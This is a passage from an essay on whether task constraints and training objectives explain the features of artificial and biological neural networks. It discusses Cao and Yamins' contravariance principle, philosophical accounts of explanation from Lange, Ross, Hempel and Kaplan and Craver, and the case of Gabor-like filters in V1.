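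*Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compared 24 openly available language models, again through nearest neighbours. A text's neighbours changed from layer to layer within a model, but tended to be similar in layers at corresponding depths of different models. For example, a layer a quarter of the way through one model tended to resemble a layer about a quarter of the way through another, even if the models had different numbers of layers.

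The neighbours change from layer to layer, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the texts had obvious similarities any reasonable representation would preserve. If that were so, every layer should have had much the same neighbours. The models instead seem to go through a similar series of representations, stretched or compressed to fit the number of layers. Kapoor and colleagues found a similar correspondence between vision networks.

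The contravariance principle predicts this kind of agreement, since all 24 models share the demanding task of predicting internet text. But the models also share most of their architecture and probably much of their training text. The study has no easier task for comparison, so it can't show that the difficulty of the task caused the agreement.

The study also does not test the prediction in *Contravariance Theory* that feedforward units match one to one. Nearest neighbours stay the same when a representation is rotated, so they cannot show whether units match individually or only as mixtures of other units. A direct test would be to train language models of the same size on simpler and richer collections of text, then compare their feedforward units.

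## Do constraints explain networks or only describe the result?

Constraints explain why a network has a feature if they helped to produce it and different constraints would have produced something else. They usually do not explain how the feature works. Most objections to constraint-based explanation apply to some uses of it but not others.

### Can a tautology explain anything?

Cao and Yamins concede that the contravariance principle is a tautology. A statement that is true whatever happens seems unable to explain why one thing happened and not another. For example, "All bachelors are unmarried" does not explain why a particular man never married.

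The philosopher Marc Lange argues in *Because Without Cause* (2016) that necessary truths can help to explain. In one of his examples, a mother fails to share 23 whole strawberries equally among three children because 23 is not divisible by three. The explanation combines this necessary truth with two facts that could have been different, the number of strawberries and the number of children. Lange calls this an explanation by constraint because the arithmetic rules out every way of succeeding.

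The contravariance principle can play the same role in an explanation as the arithmetic, but by itself it explains nothing about any network. An explanation also needs two premises that could be false: that the network had to do a certain task, and that every solution available to its architecture has the feature being explained. For the ramp described earlier, the second premise is provable, since every solution needs at least two rectified units, one for each bend. Nobody has proved anything similar for object recognition, and the principle is no evidence for it because it is a tautology.

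### Which way does the explanation run?

In *The directionality of distinctively mathematical explanations* (2017), Carl Craver and Mark Povich object that Lange's explanations can be reversed equally well. Suppose a mother shared her strawberries equally among her three children. It follows that she didn't have 23, but the equal sharing doesn't explain how many she had.

This is a serious problem for the constraint-based approach, because its explanations usually run in the suspicious direction, from what a network does to how it is built. Everyone would agree that a network with one hidden unit fails to produce the ramp because it has only one unit. But on the constraint-based approach, a successful network has at least two units because it produces the ramp, which looks like explaining the number of strawberries by the way they were shared.

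The direction of explanation depends on how the network got its parts. Suppose an engineer rolls a die to choose the number of hidden units, gets a two, and trains the network successfully. The two units help explain the success, but the success does not explain why there are two. Another engineer starts with 100 units and repeatedly removes some and retrains for as long as the network can still produce the ramp. If two units remain, there are two because the task requires two. At least three would have remained if the curve had three bends. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but only the second engineer's procedure makes the number of units depend on what the task requires.

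Training and natural selection can respond to requirements in this way. The philosopher Lauren Ross allows for such cases in *The explanatory nature of constraints* (2023), which distinguishes causal constraints from those imposed by mathematics or the laws of nature. Moving a river's banks changes where the water goes, even though the banks do not push it along. Similarly, a training task can be a cause of a network's features without being part of the network.

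Optimality explanations in biology also rely on a process. The standard example is Ronald Fisher's account of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose 40 males and 60 females produce 120 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so males average three young and females two. Parents who tend to have sons will therefore have more grandchildren, and males will become more common until the advantage disappears. If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, this happens at equal numbers. The explanation doesn't need most of a population's history because nearly any starting ratio would lead to the same result. A network's task can explain a feature in the same way if training produces that feature from nearly any random start.

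### Saying why is not saying how

Someone who knows only that a network learned to add numbers on a clock face can't tell whether it multiplies positions on a circle or averages them. Many philosophers of neuroscience would say that this person doesn't yet have an explanation, because an explanation must describe the mechanism. David Kaplan and Craver set out the best-known version of this requirement in 2011, calling it the model-to-mechanism mapping requirement, or 3M. As Grujičić describes it, the variables in a model must correspond to the parts, activities and organisation of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables must correspond to real causal relations. Saying that a network was trained to recognise objects doesn't meet this requirement, because it doesn't identify any of the network's parts.

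Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *From Frege to ChatGPT*, use an example from the philosopher Gareth Evans to show that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. A language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and a rule for combining them, while another has learned all 100 sentences as wholes. Both understand every sentence. Russin and colleagues argue that a psychological theory has to identify the mechanism behind the behaviour, because otherwise it only redescribes what the speakers do.

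The best reply is that Cao and Yamins use constraints to supplement mechanistic explanation. They want a model to be both a mechanistic and an intelligible account of a system, and the constraints explain why the system has one mechanism and not another.

Constraints can also narrow the search for the mechanism. Suppose both speakers learn a sentence with a new name. The speaker who knows the rule can then understand the name with all ten predicates, but the speaker who memorised a list can understand only one more sentence. Requiring speakers to understand new names this way therefore rules out the memorised list. We still would not know how a brain or a network stores the words or applies the rule, and Russin and colleagues recommend looking inside networks to find out.

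Grujičić also argues that image networks do not even show how object recognition could possibly work in the brain. A good "how-possibly" model can be very unrealistic. Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of housing showed that neighbourhoods can become segregated merely because people prefer not to be in a minority. It left out nearly everything about real cities but isolated one factor that makes a difference. Grujičić thinks image networks fail to isolate such a factor because their architectural constraints are too few and some are implausible. For instance, the networks have from eight to 200 layers, and many have no feedback connections, which are plentiful in the visual pathway.

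This criticism applies to a single network that researchers compare with a brain without varying the network's constraints. It applies less well to experiments that change one constraint at a time. In the experiments on upside-down faces, networks showed the human inversion effect only if they had learned to tell individual people apart, so those experiments isolated a factor that makes a difference. However, they explain the inversion effect, not how neurons represent faces.

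### Objectives chosen after the result

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many evolutionary biologists of storytelling. They said these biologists assumed that each trait was an adaptation, proposed a purpose for it and, if that failed, proposed another, rarely considering that the trait might have no purpose. The title refers to spandrels, the tapering triangular spaces left over where a dome rests on arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the arches around them.

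Modellers can tell the same kind of story with objectives. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) proposes testing possible objectives for a neuron until one agrees well with the data, then declaring that the neuron is optimising that objective or something very close to it. If someone tries 20 wrong objectives, each with an independent 5% chance of fitting well by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will fit.

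There is also always some objective that fits perfectly. Whatever weights w* a network has, they minimise

‖w − w*‖²,

which is zero at w* and larger everywhere else. But this objective only restates the weights. *Desiderata for normative models of synaptic plasticity* (2023) considers it very hard to determine which objective best explains a neural system. It adds that some learning rules make more sense without one. For example, the rule in a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory, is useful because it creates stable patterns of activity that the network can return to, and not because it directly minimises an objective.

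Cao and Yamins reply that modellers can test their stories by training networks, whereas biologists can't rerun evolution. Someone who chooses an objective before seeing the recordings risks being wrong. An objective found by trial and error can still be tested on new recordings. In the example above, a wrong objective that fitted the first recordings by luck would have only a 5% chance of fitting an independent set.

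An untrained network is a good check for spandrels, because any feature it already has must come from the architecture or the starting weights. But training experiments can only show that an objective can produce a feature, not that it did so in an animal's evolution. Researchers also run into the old problem if they keep adjusting the objective until the feature appears, which was a central complaint in the dispute over grid cells.

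### Few solutions, or few that anyone has imagined?

Cao and Yamins argue that object recognition has few solutions, citing as part of their evidence that researchers tried many designs before finding one that worked. Russin and colleagues point out that people may believe there are few solutions because they have failed to imagine others, not because few exist. Even if there are few, there could be more than one, and the networks' solutions might then differ in interesting ways from those researchers had thought of.

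This has already happened with modular addition. Researchers described the clock method and later discovered the pizza method in networks that nobody had designed to use it.

Some evidence about the number of solutions, however, does not depend on researchers' imagination. A theorem about an architecture covers every network of that type, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers can also search automatically for alternatives, as Qian and Pehlevan did when they penalised networks for resembling the usual solution. If each run of such a search has a 20% chance of finding an existing alternative, the chance that 20 independent runs all miss it is only about 1%. But repeating the search will not help if it cannot reach the alternatives at all, so a claim that few solutions exist depends on how well the search covers the possibilities.

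An explanation of a single feature may not need that claim anyway, as long as nearly all the solutions share the feature.

### Prediction without understanding

The most accurate models of the brain tend to be the hardest to understand. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, describes this trend in decoders, programs that predict an intended arm movement from activity in the motor cortex. An early decoder gave each neuron a preferred direction and added these directions together, weighted by how strongly each neuron fired. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires twice as strongly as one that prefers "left" and all the others are silent, the predicted movement is about 27 degrees to the left of straight down. Some of the decoder's assumptions are false, but it is easy to see what it will predict. Newer decoders are recurrent networks,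 which perform better but do not allow this kind of reasoning.

Chirimuuta thinks the trade-off will last because, even if someone recovered the equations from a trained network, they would be nonlinear and have far more terms than the older ones. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares the situation to astronomy, which used epicycles (circles moving on circles) to predict the planets' motions for a thousand years. It also describes a transformer that predicted simulated orbits without discovering the laws behind them, so the task evidently did not force the network to represent those laws.

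Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that understanding a model is different from understanding the phenomenon it represents. A model may be hard to understand because training produces a working network without an explanation of how it works, or because any explanation found later is complicated. Crook and Kästner argue that analysing the trained network can provide the missing explanation, and that a difficult model may then teach us more about the brain than an easy one. Their argument is convincing as long as someone can carry out the analysis.

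Chirimuuta's argument also concerns only networks fitted directly to neural recordings. These networks cannot be used to answer the question "why this encoding function and not another?" Chirimuuta contrasts them with efficient-coding explanations, which can answer it by showing why processing information in a certain way would be efficient. Efficient-coding explanations are constraint-based, so part of Chirimuuta's criticism supports explaining networks by their constraints. A goal-driven network at least comes with a proposed reason for its features, although nobody can predict most of its responses by eye.

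### Which accounts of explanation allow constraints?

Philosophers disagree about whether a constraint can explain because they disagree about what an explanation must provide. Carl Hempel's older standard was that we explain something by showing that it was to be expected. Chirimuuta objects that by this standard an accurate but opaque network would count as explaining the neurons whose responses it predicts, even though it does not show why they respond as they do.

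| Account | When does a task explain a network's feature? |
|---|---|
| Expectation (Hempel) | When the feature was to be expected, given the task |
| Explanation by constraint (Lange) | When no network of that kind could have done the task without the feature |
| Causal constraint (Ross) | When the task limited what training could produce, so that a different task could have produced something else |
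| Optimality | When training or selection leads to the feature from most starting points |
| Mechanism (Kaplan and Craver) | Never by itself, because it does not identify the parts or what they do |

Ross's causal account suits trained networks best. Lange's account requires the feature being explained to be unavoidable, so it would exclude edge detectors that appear in nine out of ten successful networks. Hempel's cannot exclude explanations that run backwards, from effect to cause. Ross's can explain features that are common but not unavoidable. It also excludes backwards explanations, because changing the task changes the network, while editing the finished network does not change the task it was trained on.

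### The recipe or the mechanism?

Lillicrap and Kording want neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works, and to do so by studying its architecture, objective and learning rule. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (Richards, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) proposed organising neuroscience around the same three components.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that the recipe for training a network is more useful than the finished weights. Someone given only a trained image network could use it to label images but would have little idea how to build a network for another task. They also argue that genes cannot specify each of the brain's connections separately. Human DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits of information, much of it redundant, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. Even one bit per connection would require about 17,000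 times as much information as DNA can hold. Scientists may still be able to understand the rules that genes do specify.

Many neuroscientists hope for something in between, a short description of what the trained brain computes. They often compare this to describing a gas by its temperature and pressure without tracking every atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt the comparison because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life.

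Those who insist on mechanism reply that a recipe doesn't explain how a particular network works. Turner and colleagues trained recurrent networks with identical settings and found several different kinds of solution, so the recipe can't explain why a particular network timed its pulses in one way and not another. The Transmitter's *Trading places* reports that neuroscientists have responded enthusiastically to a call to trace every neuron in an artificial network and its connections, using methods such as recording from single units and switching off circuits.

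Thompson doubts that an explanation has to be compact, and argues that science mainly aims to understand phenomena, not theories. Scientists can fully understand a theory that turns out to be false, so a recipe is not a good explanation merely because it is easy to grasp.

### Which disagreements are real?

Colaço, Poldrack, Craver and colleagues argue that the question "do deep networks explain the visual system?" is badly posed. They recommend stating what counts as an explanation, what needs explaining, which features of the model are supposed to match the brain, how much of the explanation the model provides, and what has to be intelligible to whom.

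Following this advice resolves much of the dispute between recipe and mechanism. "Why do nearly all networks trained on this task develop edge detectors?" is about the recipe, while "How does this network tell a cat from a dog?" is about one trained network, and a good answer to one may be useless for the other. Colaço and Poldrack draw a comparison with the electrical impulse of a nerve cell. Scientists explain it with several models, some of ion channels and others of voltage, because no single model answers every question about it.

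Their advice also helps identify which criticisms matter. Nobody claims that a network layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons, so pointing out the difference doesn't refute any claim. But many researchers claim that successive layers correspond to successive visual areas. Colaço and Poldrack cite a 2022 experiment that challenges this claim, in which Sexton and Love fed brain activity into a network. Sexton and Love found that activity from even the early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only if they mapped it to a late layer.

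Some disagreements remain after everyone has stated their question. Two people who want to know why the visual system has a certain feature can still disagree about whether object recognition shaped it, or whether another kind of system could have performed the same task. Experiments can provide evidence on both questions. Whether an explanation must be intelligible to anyone is a philosophical question that neural recordings won't settle.

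### Four tests for an explanatory constraint

The objections suggest four ways to tell whether a constraint explains a feature or only describes it:

- **The contrast is explicit.** "Why does the network have edge detectors?" could mean "and not detectors for single pixels" or "and not detectors for whole objects". A constraint may explain one of these and not the other.
- **The constraint came before the result.** If researchers chose the objective because it produced the feature, they need to test it on something they did not already know.
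- **Changing the constraint changes the feature as predicted.** This gives the explanation a direction, which a correlation between task and feature does not have.
- **Alternatives fail.** Researchers have to look for networks that do the task without the feature, and for other constraints that would also produce it.

A constraint can pass all four tests without revealing the mechanism. If it passes only some, it may partly explain the feature, particularly when it makes the feature likely but not inevitable.

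### Do constraints explain the filters in V1?

There are two competing constraint-based explanations for the Gabor-like filters in primary visual cortex (V1). Olshausen and Field explain the filters as a way to represent natural images with little activity, while Cao and Yamins explain them by V1's role as the front end of a system that has to recognise objects.

Olshausen and Field's objective explains why the filters are small striped patches rather than patterns that spread over the whole image, but not why V1 has such filters and the retina does not. The cells that send signals out of the retina mostly have round receptive fields, although they receive light from the same scenes. Explaining this difference would require another constraint, perhaps the limited number of fibres in the optic nerve.

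Researchers had known about the striped receptive fields for decades before the objective was proposed. Still, the objective has no term for stripes or orientations, and the exact form of its sparseness term mattered little. The objective did less well on a fairer test, the length of the filters relative to their width.

The controls that used artificial images or removed the reward for sparseness show that changing the constraints changes the program's filters. The evidence from animals is less specific. In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported that kittens raised among stripes of one orientation had few or no V1 cells that preferred the perpendicular orientation. So the visual environment matters in cats too, but the experiment did not test whether sparseness does.

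The search for alternatives is the weakest part of the case. Reconstruction without sparseness fails to produce Gabor-like filters, but Cao and Yamins note that an early layer of an object-recognition network behaves much like a bank of them. Sparseness is therefore enough to produce such filters but may not be necessary. The objective also doesn't specify the mechanism. Olshausen and Field's program searched for the best set of activities for each image, but a brain could reach similar responses in some other way.

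The object-recognition explanation has a different pattern of strengths and weaknesses:

| Test | Efficient representation of images | Front end for object recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Small striped patches, not patterns spread over the image | V1's actual responses, not those of a Gabor bank |
| Constraint came first | No, the filters were already known | Mostly, since nobody used V1 recordings to train the network |
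| Changing it changes the result | Yes, in simulations | Doubtful, since some untrained networks match V1 as well or better |
| Alternatives fail | Some do, but object recognition also produces similar filters | Gabor filters predict V1 less well, but Cadena and colleagues did not test sparse coding |

The third row is the main problem for Cao and Yamins. If a network matches V1 before it has learned to recognise anything, the task cannot have produced the match. However, the studies disagree about whether untrained networks match V1, and the answer seems to depend on how researchers measure similarity. A better experiment would train one architecture on the same photographs with each objective, keep an untrained copy, and compare all three networks with V1 on the images where their predictions differ most.
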